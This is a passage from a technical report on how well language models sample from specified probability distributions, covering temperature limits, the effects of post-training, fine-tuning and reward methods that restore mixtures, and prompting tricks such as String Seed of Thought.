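There is little evidence on whether models can predict their own choice frequencies. To test this, researchers would ask a model how many of 100 fresh conversations with a given prompt would end in A, then run those conversations and count. None of the experiments above does this. Kumaran and colleagues come closest, since they used confidence from one set of conversations to predict behavior in another, but the researchers made that prediction, and the models never forecast how often they would skip a question.

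A model's stated probability can match the target and still be wrong as a forecast of the model's behavior. GPT-4o described the 70/30 target as 0.70 and 0.30 but named A in every call. The 0.70 was correct as a restatement of the instruction, but it would have been wrong by 30 percentage points as a forecast of how often GPT-4o would name A.

A good test would also need prompts on which models differ. For most unequal two-option targets, anyone who knows about the step-function response can guess that a model will name the likelier option almost every time. Equal targets are more informative. With "sun" and "moon" at 50% each, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favored "sun" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored "moon". If a model could predict its own preference better than another model could predict it, the first model would have some knowledge of its own habits.

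In Foster's experiments, many replies from Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning included a rough forecast, stating that the model could not draw at random. The statement was broadly true of both models when they reasoned first, but it is a general remark that models may have learned from text about language models, and it does not give a frequency.

Jang and colleagues tested a prompt that told GPT-4o how often it had given each answer over 200 runs, for example that it had picked the digit 3 in 94.5% of them, and that this was far from the target. The total variation distance (TV) from the target fell from 0.74 to 0.66 for the even split over five numbers and from 0.48 to 0.31 for the fair coin. It did not change for the other three targets. GPT-4o could not correct its frequencies even when the prompt listed them, so forecasting them accurately would probably not be enough to produce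 the right mixture.

### Is describing simply the easier task?

One objection to comparing describing with sampling is that sampling is harder. A model can describe a distribution correctly with a single reply that never varies, but to sample correctly, its replies must have the right probabilities across many calls. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is easier for current models. They reply that the comparison matters because simulated surveys and similar applications rely on the harder task.

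The objection is clearly right about lists. If a model drew the values at random, two lists for the same target would have them in different orders. GPT-4o's ten lists for each of the five targets were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.96 between the orders of their values. For the fair coin, it mostly alternated between heads and tails.

The lists were also too accurate to be random. Jang and colleagues collected ten lists of 20 values from each of the five other models. For the even split over the numbers 1 to 5, four of the models produced every number exactly 40 times. A perfect sampler would do that about once in 28,000 attempts.

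Yang and Zhang observed this balancing within a single reply. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for two answers. When the target probability of "1" was just under one half, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". Once the target passed one half, both answers flipped. The average was close to the target, but anyone who saw the first answer could predict the second.

When models were asked for ten answers at a time, each with a 15% chance of being "1", the number of "1"s varied too little from reply to reply. If the answers were independent, about 20% of replies would contain no "1", 35% would contain exactly one, and 18% would contain three or more. Four of the five models usually gave exactly one "1", and the fifth, Qwen 3, gave none in 98.8% of its replies.

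Token probabilities lead to the same conclusion for some models. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for lists of several hundred numbers and recorded the probabilities at each step. One target gave the number 4 a probability of 20% and eight other numbers 10% each. DeepSeek V3's lists were close to this target, with a total variation distance of about 0.05. But at a typical step the model gave almost all of the probability to a single number, so the earlier values largely determined the next one. GPT-4o, Mistral Small and two others spread their probabilities more widely, but still less than the target required.

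The advantage of lists disappears when a list has only one entry. Jang and colleagues varied the length of the list while keeping the request the same.

| Values in the list | Even split over 1 to 5 | Fair coin | 70/30 choice | Uneven five-option target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

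When the list has only one value, GPT-4o's errors are about as large as when it is simply asked for a draw. It therefore did better with longer lists because it could use several entries to produce the right proportions, not because the word "list" changed how it understood the task.

The gap also appears when the model cannot copy the distribution from the prompt, as in the gene-assignment task. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys without giving it the distribution of answers. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 fictional respondents with specified ages, incomes, political parties and other traits. In the other, it estimated in a single reply how the population had answered. The fictional respondents' pooled answers had a TV of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 for the estimate.

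Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer 50 times for each of 100 combinations of fictional respondent and question, and 57 of the combinations produced the same answer every time. A real person might be just as consistent, so this is not necessarily an error. The error is in the pooled result, and choosing fictional respondents who matched the people in each survey did not reduce it.

GPT-4o's errors in the two versions were almost completely uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.008, which suggests that they have different causes. If poor knowledge of public opinion caused both, GPT-4o should have done badly on the same questions in both versions. Even on the 25 questions where its estimates were worst, they were closer to the survey results than the pooled answers were, with a TV of 0.34 against 0.49. The comparison is imperfect because one version asks about a population and the other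 about a single person.

Greater difficulty also doesn't explain how GPT-4o's probabilities respond to an instruction. The sampler supplies the randomness, and a 70/30 choice between two tokens requires only a difference of about 0.85 between their scores. When the prompt included no probabilities, the scores of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by 6.5. If GPT-4o were attempting the right task and falling short, the 70/30 instruction should have narrowed that difference at least slightly. Instead, the difference widened to 14.75, which made the less likely answer even rarer.

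## What post-training does to output probabilities, and training that corrects them

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to narrow a gap as wide as GPT-4o's, but it fails for most targets, so a lasting fix has to change the scores the model assigns to tokens. Comparisons of models before and after post-training show that much of the distortion arises during post-training, and several groups have tried to undo it with further training.

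### Why temperature cannot repair a collapsed choice

If the scores of two options differ by *g*, then at temperature *T* the likelier option has exp(*g*/*T*) times the probability of the other. A target ratio of *r* to 1 therefore requires

*T* = *g* / ln *r*

For a gap of 14 and a 70/30 target, *r* is 7/3 and *T* is 14/ln(7/3), or about 16.5. Even at *T* = 2, the maximum in OpenAI's interface, the less likely option would appear only about once in 1,100 draws.

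The right temperature also depends on the target. The table shows the values needed if the gap stays at 14.

| Target | Temperature needed |
|---|---|
| 99/1 | 3.0 |
| 90/10 | 6.4 |
| 70/30 | 16.5 |
| 55/45 | 70 |
| 50/50 | no finite value |

The gap also varies between prompts. Of the gaps that Jang and colleagues measured, the smallest (3.75, on a 50/30/20 target) would need a temperature of about 7, and the largest (over 16, on an uneven five-way target) would need at least 56. A user would have to measure the gap and work out a new temperature for every prompt.

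Such temperatures would also raise the combined probability of the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 30 below the top answer. Together they are about a hundred-millionth as likely as the top answer at temperature 1, but about 16,000 times as likely at 16.5, where almost every draw would produce an unrelated token.

Adjusting the temperature cannot change which option is more likely. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678 for the coin that was supposed to land heads 0.5% of the time, and no temperature could have made heads less likely than tails.

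Arabi and colleagues measured how much adjusting the temperature could help at best. For each of 100 target distributions, they searched for the temperature that brought this model closest to the target, which a user could do only by already knowing the correct probabilities. The median excess TV (the error beyond what chance would produce) fell from 0.589 to 0.478. The best single temperature for all 100 targets, 2.76, lowered it to 0.514. Excluding invalid answers from the draw did not help. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, but the answers still failed the statistical tests, and the models often broke the required answer format.

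### Base models and their post-trained versions

A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. If post-training causes the collapse, the base model should spread its probability more widely than the post-trained model does on the same request.

Gu and colleagues compared the two directly by asking for a random digit with reasoning switched off and reading the first token's probabilities. The table shows the results for the base version of OLMo 3 7B and its reasoning version, Think.

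| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Think | 0.6% | 0.02% | 1% | 69% | 4% | 8% | 0.1% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The TV from an even split is 0.11 for the base model and 0.65 for Think. Similarly, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a TV of 0.12, while the post-trained version put 97% of its probability on two digits. These figures come from the models' own probabilities rather than counts of answers, so sampling noise doesn't contribute to the difference.

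*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* made the same comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1, using 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10 per model. It compared the base model with four post-trained versions of it, one from Meta and three from successive stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. On a chi-square measure, the post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times further from an even split than the base model. The most common answer was 7 both before and after post-training, but its margin was much smaller before. Post-training seems to have magnified a preference that the base model learned from text.

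Size did not help. For every version, including the base model, the 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than the one with 8 billion.

Results were more mixed for lists of ten numbers. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tülu versions had more even overall frequencies than the base model, but this was because they avoided repeats. A list of ten random integers from 0 to 10 most often contains three repeats, and so did the base models' lists. For every post-trained model, the most common number of repeats was zero.

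### How well base models follow unequal probabilities

An even split is an easy target for a model whose probabilities are already spread out. Jang and colleagues also tested unequal targets, using base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 7B. Their five targets were a fair coin, an even split over the numbers 1 to 5, and the three in the table. The table's last two columns give the TV of a model that always names an option with the highest stated probability and of one that ignores the stated probabilities and picks every option equally often.

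| Target | Llama base / tuned | Mistral base / tuned | Qwen base / tuned | Always likeliest | Always even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mean of all five | 0.19 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

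The post-trained models had a higher mean error in all three families. Qwen collapsed completely, since its error on each of the five targets equals that of a model that gives one answer every time. Llama is a partial exception, because its post-trained version almost hit the 70/30 target, which its base version missed by 0.15. But the post-trained version missed the fair coin by 0.41, choosing the same face about 91% of the time.

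The base models also missed both uneven five-way targets, with errors between 0.30 and 0.37, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.05 after 200 draws. Their mean errors were no better than the 0.18 of a model that always splits evenly. Mistral's and Qwen's small errors on the 70/30 target suggest some response to the instruction, but most of the base models' advantage could come from having flatter probabilities rather than from following the specified strategy.

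Jang and colleagues showed the base models three worked examples before each question, because base models do not reliably follow instructions alone. They gave the post-trained models only the question, in their usual chat format. This favors the base models, so some of the difference could come from the prompt.

### Adding the training update a little at a time

To remove that difference, Jang and colleagues gave both versions the same example-based prompt and changed only the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's, multiplied the difference by a factor *α*, and added it back to the base model:

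new weights = base weights + *α* × (post-trained weights − base weights)

Setting *α* = 0 gives the base model, and *α* = 1 gives the released post-trained model. Values in between apply part of the change, and *α* = 1.25 applies more than all of it. The table gives the mean TV over the same five targets for Qwen2.5 and for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo line.

| *α* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
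|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to fully post-trained | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error grew as more of the update was applied. Past *α* = 1, the models became more certain rather than erratic. The average probability of Qwen's most likely answer rose from 0.59 at *α* = 0 to 0.85 at 1 and 0.95 at 1.25.

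With the prompt held fixed, post-training raised Qwen's error by 0.26. The increase was 0.34 when the post-trained model received its usual chat format, so the change in the weights accounts for roughly three-quarters of that increase and the change in prompt for the rest.

Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model after ordinary pretraining on trillions more tokens, and its mean error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

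OLMo 2 has a publicly released version from each stage of post-training, which makes it possible to see where the error builds up.

| Stage | What the training does | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | predicts the next token of ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | imitates example answers | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization | favors the better of two answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | rewards answers that pass an automatic check | 0.442 |

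The error rose at every stage, mostly in the first two. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures do not show the effect of any stage on its own. For example, reinforcement learning might increase the error more in a base model than in one that is already quite certain. The comparisons also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the companies behind the largest models have not released matching base versions.

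### What the lost randomness costs in games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* tested models at rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their move probabilities and played whatever beat the most likely move. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds, with the earlier rounds in its prompt. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one.

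The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds. The two numbers in each cell are for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even play | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −22 / −15 | 34 / 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −25 / −21 | −18 / 6 |
| Tülu, preference optimization | −35 / −34 | −50 / −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40 / −34 | −55 / −34 |
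| Meta's own version | −37 / −50 | −13 / −38 |

The base model did best in all four columns but was well short of even play. The program always played against the model's most likely move, so the model's loss rate shows how concentrated its probabilities were. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49% of its rock-paper-scissors rounds, so its most likely move in each round had an average probability of about one half. Meta's post-trained version lost 67%, and even play would lose 33%.

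The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. An opponent could exploit that pattern without seeing any probabilities, by relying most on the model to play its favorite move in the round after it wins.

### Why rewarding single answers removes mixtures

Reinforcement learning usually scores each answer by itself, so it gives the model no reason to keep a mixture. If one answer earns even slightly more than another on average, the best policy is to give it every time. If both earn the same, so does every mixture of them, and the reward doesn't correct the model when it drifts towards one answer.

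*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) reports this drift. The researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model until it solved math problems about equally often in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French. They then rewarded only correct final answers, whatever the language. The model moved mostly to Chinese on one set of problems and to Spanish on another. On programming tasks, it began with an even mixture of five programming languages and largely went back to Python.

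The argument does not explain all the comparisons above. OLMo 2's error rose under supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards, and Mistral's output distribution collapsed even though its makers describe post-training without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jang and colleagues do not settle which part of post-training is responsible in these cases.

### Fine-tuning on known distributions

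Fine-tuning can also spread probabilities out again. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 post-trained models to draw numbers from specified distributions. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS lines and ranged from 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt named a distribution and its parameters and asked for exactly one number.

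The researchers compared two kinds of training signal. In hard-target fine-tuning, a program draws a number from the correct distribution, and the model trains on it as if it were the right answer. The same prompt returns many times with a fresh draw. For a 70/30 choice, a model that gives A probability *p* has an average loss of

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest at *p* = 0.7, so the model does best by matching the proportions of the draws. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with varied answers. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore preserve a mixture if the example answers to a prompt appear in the right proportions.

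Soft-target fine-tuning trains the model directly on the correct probabilities. Many answers are several tokens long, so the method must convert whole-answer probabilities into next-token probabilities. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities of all valid answers that begin with the text so far and continue with that token.

Suppose a model must choose a number from 1 to 12 with equal probability, and each digit is one token. Four of the numbers begin with 1 (1, 10, 11 and 12), so the first token should be 1 with probability 4/12 and each of the digits 2 to 9 with probability 1/12. After a 1, the model should stop, write 0, write 1 or write 2 with probability 1/4 each. The same calculation would work for actions such as "move left" and "move right", which share their first word.

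Baldelli and colleagues used 189 training steps for soft targets, which contain the whole distribution, and 1,988 for hard targets, which contain one draw from that distribution. When they gave both methods the same number of steps, they could not distinguish the results statistically.

The training used 24 families of distributions, and the tests used 12 others, including a simple two-outcome choice, a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities, and a mixture with four separate peaks. Error was measured as the Wasserstein distance from the target, relative to the target's spread. On the new families, it fell for nearly every model, with a median reduction to between a quarter and a half of its original size. The improvement did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt, since the worst of four rewordings after training gave better results than the best one before training.

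Part of the effect carried over to requests with no stated distribution. On prompts such as those asking for a random city or food, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability rose by a factor of ten to a hundred. When the models wrote multiple-choice questions, the correct answers became only somewhat more balanced. A request for a random city doesn't define a distribution, so a wider range of cities shows that the model's answers vary more but not that they follow an intended distribution.

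Training made some models worse, mainly at arithmetic. The researchers also turned off written reasoning in the models that support it, so the results apply to immediate answers. The reasoning models in Foster's experiments usually settled on an answer in their written reasoning, which this training does not address.

### A reward for each answer

Arabi and colleagues adapted reinforcement learning to reward a mixture instead of removing one. They built on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

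Whether a model follows a 70/30 target can only be measured across a group of answers. But giving every answer the same score for how closely the group's proportions match the target provides no training signal, because training subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If all 64 answers score −0.24, the average is also −0.24, and every answer is left with zero. In a short trial of this reward, the training signal was exactly zero at every step.

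The reward therefore has to differ between answers in the same group. Arabi and colleagues start from a measure of the distance between the model's probabilities *π*(*x*) and the target *q*(*x*):

*D* = Σ (*π*(*x*) − *q*(*x*))²

Adding a little probability to answer *x* changes *D* at a rate of 2(*π*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)). An answer should earn the opposite of this, so that it gains when it makes the distance smaller. The model's exact probabilities are usually unknown, but the other answers in the group provide an estimate of them. The reward for an answer is therefore

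*A* = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 70/30 and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers are also A, a share of 0.937, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.937), or about −0.47. For each B, only 3 of the other 63 are B, a share of 0.048, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.048), or about +0.50. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, −0.41, which leaves about −0.06 for each A and +0.92 for each B, so the training step makes B more likely.

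For a 70/30 target and groups of 64, a group with 45 As and 19 Bs is close to the target. The rewards are then about +0.003 and +0.03, so the pressure to change the proportions almost disappears. Leaving each answer out of its own count avoids a push towards fewer distinct answers. Subtracting the average brings back a small push of this kind, which in theory moves the point where training settles from 70% to about 70.3%.

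### When every answer in the group agrees

The method can fail on the most skewed models, because it has no effect when all the sampled answers are the same. If all 64 answers are A, then A's share among the other answers is 1, and each answer's reward is 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6. The average is also −0.6, so every answer is again left with zero after the average is subtracted. The negative reward reflects that A is too common, but the group contains no B for training to make more likely.

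The chance that a group of 64 contains at least one B depends on how far the model has already collapsed. If the model gives B a probability of 5%, about 96% of groups will contain one. At 1%, 47% will. With a gap of 14 between the scores, as in GPT-4o, only about one group in 19,000 would contain a B, and training would spend nearly all its computing time on groups that provide no information about the mixture.

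Arabi and colleagues did not face this problem to the same degree, because their small Qwen model still varied its answers, often too much. Kulkarni and colleagues did face it, because their model initially wrote almost all of its mathematics solutions in English. They used supervised fine-tuning to introduce the other four languages before starting reinforcement learning. Even then, the share of a wanted language later fell below 2% in some runs, and the reward could not bring a language back once it had vanished from the groups. Soft-target and hard-target fine-tuning avoid this problem because their training answers come from the target distribution rather than from the model.

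### Results on new distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families, including biased coins. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor. They also used a supervised method to train the same model directly on the stated probabilities. The table gives the median excess TV and the scores on two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and IFEval for following instructions. The first two rows exclude the Zipf distributions, a training family with many very rare outcomes.

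| | Untrained | Supervised | Per-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| General knowledge | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Following instructions | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The supervised method fitted familiar kinds of distribution more closely but damaged the model's other abilities. The comparison is not entirely fair to it, because its learning rate was five times as high and it lacked the penalty that kept the reward-trained model close to its starting point.

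On new families of distributions, reward training removed 36% of the excess error, but results varied widely between families. The error fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for the logarithmic series but did not improve for the distribution of the number of boxes left empty when balls fall into them at random.

Biased coins, the closest match to a mixed strategy with two actions, were among the training families. The median excess error on biased coins fell from 0.361 to 0.034. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. Heads would still come up about eight times as often as it should, which would matter in a game where the rare action carries a large penalty.

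Rare outcomes are also the reason the size of the reward matters. Arabi and colleagues tried a simpler version that gives +1 to an answer that is too rare in the group and −1 to one that is too common. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1% counts as too rare if it does not appear among the other 63 answers, and too common if it appears at least once. The same is true for a target of 1%, so in both cases the reward raises the outcome's probability until it reaches about 1.1%. This version worked about as well as the full one on most families, but on the Zipf targets its median TV after training was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full version.

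Scoring whole groups of answers can produce some signal if there are several groups to compare. Arabi and colleagues split 256 answers into four groups and scored each group against the average of the four. This did not lower the median error on the training targets outside the Zipf family, but it removed 25% to 31% of the excess error on the new families, where the uncertainty ranges overlapped with those of the per-answer reward. Rewarding individual answers is therefore clearly better on familiar distributions, but it is uncertain whether it is better on new ones.

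Rewarding spread-out answers without reference to the target raised the median excess error on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. Many targets, such as the 0.5% coin, require less randomness than the untrained model shows.

The method also worked on tasks closer to ordinary use. After training on urns with stated proportions of colored balls and on national opinion surveys with stated answer shares, the model's excess error fell by 80% to 92% on new prompts of both kinds. It fell by 61% to 72% on an unseen task about the book preferences of demographic groups. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example by counting the balls in the urn, the error fell by 56% to 69%. This last result is the most relevant to games, where a player has to work out the probabilities before following them. The training lowered the model's general knowledge score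 by 2.1 percentage points.

### Teaching a fixed mixture alongside correct answers

Kulkarni and colleagues at Meta asked whether a model can keep a chosen mixture while learning to solve problems correctly. Each training run uses one fixed set of proportions, which the model has to produce even though the prompts never state it. This is a narrower ability than deliberate mixing, because a user who wanted different proportions would have to train the model again.

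They compared four ways of rewarding an answer for being too rare. One uses the difference between the target share and the observed share, which is half of Arabi and colleagues' reward apart from counting the answer itself. Another, based on a measure called forward KL divergence, uses their ratio:

reward = target share / observed share − 1

Suppose two options each have a target of 20%, but in a group of 32, one appears once and the other 16 times. The difference gives the rare option +0.17 and the common one −0.30. The ratio gives them +5.4 and −0.60, so it pushes much harder for an option that has almost disappeared. The third measure, reverse KL divergence, uses the difference between the logarithms of the target and observed shares. The fourth, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the observed share with the midpoint between the observed and target shares.

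In a simple test, the model had to name one of five valid answers, such as one of the five oceans. The ratio came closest to the target on every measure, and the plain difference was usually furthest from it. When the researchers added a reward for correct solutions, reverse KL gave the closest match in five of six comparisons.

In mathematics, all four rewards produced nearly even mixtures of languages. A harder target gave two of the five options no probability and the others a third each. In programming, the excluded options were Python and C++, the model's strongest languages, and the choice of reward mattered more. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 0.69, was 0.006 with the reverse KL reward and 0.095 with the plain difference reward.

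Controlling the mixture reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training for correctness alone. On the grade-school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy was 80% to 84% instead of 87%. Some of this loss may come from the targets, since a model that has to write in its weaker languages more often will make more mistakes even if its ability in each language stays the same. The experiments do not separate that effect from a real loss of skill.

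## Randomness generated in the model's own text

Training changes the probabilities of the answer itself. A model could instead use the randomness it already has, since the sampler makes a new random draw for every token the model writes. A reply of several hundred tokens contains several hundred draws, far more than a choice between two options requires, but it is difficult to make the answer depend on them.

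### Why reasoning alone fails

Ordinary reasoning does not produce a specified mixed strategy. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, reasoning made Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning more deterministic. The random draws in the reasoning mostly affected how the models phrased their arguments, not which letter they chose.

Some models tried to choose randomly within their own text by imagining a die roll or a random number. These imagined numbers are also biased. For example, 78% of GPT-4o's random numbers from 1 to 100 were 42. Suppose its numbers were just as uneven inside its reasoning, and it used them for a 30/70 choice, with 1 to 30 meaning A and 31 to 100 meaning B. It would choose B at least 78% of the time, because 42 always leads to B.

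A different rule for mapping numbers to options would not help much. Any fixed rule assigns 42 to a single option, so that option gets at least the 78% of choices in which the model generates 42. For a fair coin, the total variation distance from the target would therefore be at least 0.28.

The model also already has information about which numbers lead to the more likely option when it writes one. That may be why Gemma 4 31B's pretend draws always favored the more likely letter when the target probabilities were unequal.

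### Correcting earlier choices

Foster also tested whether models do better when they can see what they have already chosen. Each model made ten decisions in a row with the same stated probabilities, and each prompt listed the model's earlier choices. A control version left out the list.

The table shows how often each model chose the letter named in the instruction when the target was one half. For the eight unequal targets, the last two columns show how often each model chose the less likely letter when it could see its record.

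| Model | Share at 1/2, no record | Share at 1/2, with record | Less likely letter chosen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% | 5 of 960 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% | 25 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% | 17 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% | 361 of 3,840 | 666 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% | 348 of 3,838 | 666 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% | 84 of 3,839 | 666 |

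When the target was one half, the record brought every model except Nemotron within five percentage points of it, but these five models got that close by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent who always bet on a switch would therefore win at least 80% of the time. Nemotron switched in only 41% of consecutive decisions, and in 26 of its 48 sequences it chose the named letter eight or nine times out of ten.

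The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma's sequences and 46 of Qwen's contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of 48. A fixed total alone would be a minor weakness, because five of each letter can be arranged in 252 orders, but the models switched letters at almost every step, which rules out almost all of those orders.

Alternating between the letters cannot produce unequal probabilities, and when the target was unequal, the commercial models and Nemotron kept choosing the more likely letter almost every time. Gemma and Qwen instead tended to match the target proportion within each sequence. When the target was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences and Qwen did so in 41, again compared with about 12 for independent draws. Both models almost never chose the less likely letter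 in the first decision of a sequence, when they had no earlier choices to correct, as is always the case for a model that makes one choice per conversation.

Asking for several answers in one reply has a similar effect. *Failure to Mix* measured how far Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were from the target, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for two answers, the error of the first answer was still 0.24, close to the 0.25 that a perfect step function would give. The first values in Gu and colleagues' lists also missed their target.

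The average of all the answers in a reply was much more accurate, and its accuracy improved with the number of answers. Rounding alone would account for most of this improvement, because a model that always wrote the whole number of 1s closest to the target would have an average error of 1/(4*D*) with *D* answers per reply.

| Answers per reply | Error of the average, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Error from rounding alone |
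|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

Yang and Zhang found that asking for ten answers and keeping only the last does not work well for a user who needs one choice, because the ninth and tenth answers were also much further from the targets than the average was. This method would also take a lot of computation if each answer were a long text, such as a research idea.

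They also doubt that picking one of the ten answers at random would work, because the number of 1s varies too little from reply to reply. But that variation does not matter to someone who keeps only one answer per reply, because the chance of picking a 1 equals the average share of 1s, which for Gemini was close to the target. The drawback is that the pick needs a random number from another source, and anyone who has one could use it to make the original choice directly.

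### From a random string to a choice

In October 2025, Misaki and Akiba, of the company Sakana AI, proposed a prompting method that makes better use of the sampler. In String Seed of Thought, the model writes a string of arbitrary characters and then calculates its choice from them. For an even choice, the calculation usually goes like this:

1. Write a long random-looking string.
2. Replace each character with its number in ASCII, a standard code in which "7" is 55 and "f" is 102.
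3. Add up the numbers.
4. Divide the total by the number of options and keep the remainder.
5. Choose the option that corresponds to the remainder.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to flip a fair coin and wrote the string `7fG2#kL9!pY4@zR6%vD1*sN0&qX5$wT8`. It decided that an even sum of the character codes would mean heads and an odd sum tails. It then counted only the odd codes, since even ones don't affect whether the sum is odd or even. There were 13, so the sum was odd and the model answered tails.

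Unequal targets need more possible results than there are options. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, DeepSeek-R1 turned a string of 31 characters into a number from 0 to 99 and answered heads if the number was below 30. It used a "rolling hash", which starts at zero and updates a running value for each character:

new value = remainder of (256 × old value + character code) ÷ 100

The first three characters, with codes 56, 115 and 68, took the value to 56, then 51, then 24. After the last character it was 29, so the answer was heads. The model made no arithmetic errors in this example.

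Unlike a plain sum, a rolling hash depends on the order of the characters as well as on which ones appear. The numbers 256 and 100 are a slightly poor choice because both are multiples of 4, so the last character alone determines the result's remainder after division by 4. If every string ended in the same character, heads would come up 28% or 32% of the time instead of 30%, even if the rest were perfectly random.

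Misaki and Akiba had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the methods in 1,200 DeepSeek-R1 replies. DeepSeek-R1 mostly used sums when the target probabilities were equal and often used rolling hashes when they were unequal.

### How small biases cancel out

The characters do not have to be perfectly random. Suppose each character has an even code 80% of the time, independently of the others. One character alone would make a poor coin, with a TV of 0.3 from an even split. The sum of two codes is even 68% of the time, because both codes are even 64% of the time and both are odd 4% of the time. Each further character brings the sum's parity closer to an even split.

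| Characters added | Chance of an even total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 60.8% |
| 5 | 53.9% |
| 10 | 50.3% |

Misaki and Akiba prove a general limit on the remaining error. For *M* options, where *M* is a prime number such as 2 or 3, and *n* independent characters,

TV ≤ ½ √(*M* − 1) × (2*d*₁) × (2*d*₂) × … × (2*d*ₙ)

Here *d*₁ is the TV between an even split and the remainders that the first character's code would give by itself, *d*₂ is the same for the second character, and so on. The limit is the product of these errors, each doubled, times half the square root of one less than the number of options. It shrinks as the string grows longer if most characters have an error below one half.

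For two options and ten characters, each character with an error of 0.3, the limit is 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.003. This matches the 50.3% in the table because the formula gives the exact error when there are two options.

An imagined random number lacks this cancellation because it is a single, strongly biased draw, and nothing later in the calculation can even it out. The string combines dozens of draws, so an opponent who could guess each character's parity 80% of the time would still have almost no idea whether the total was odd or even.

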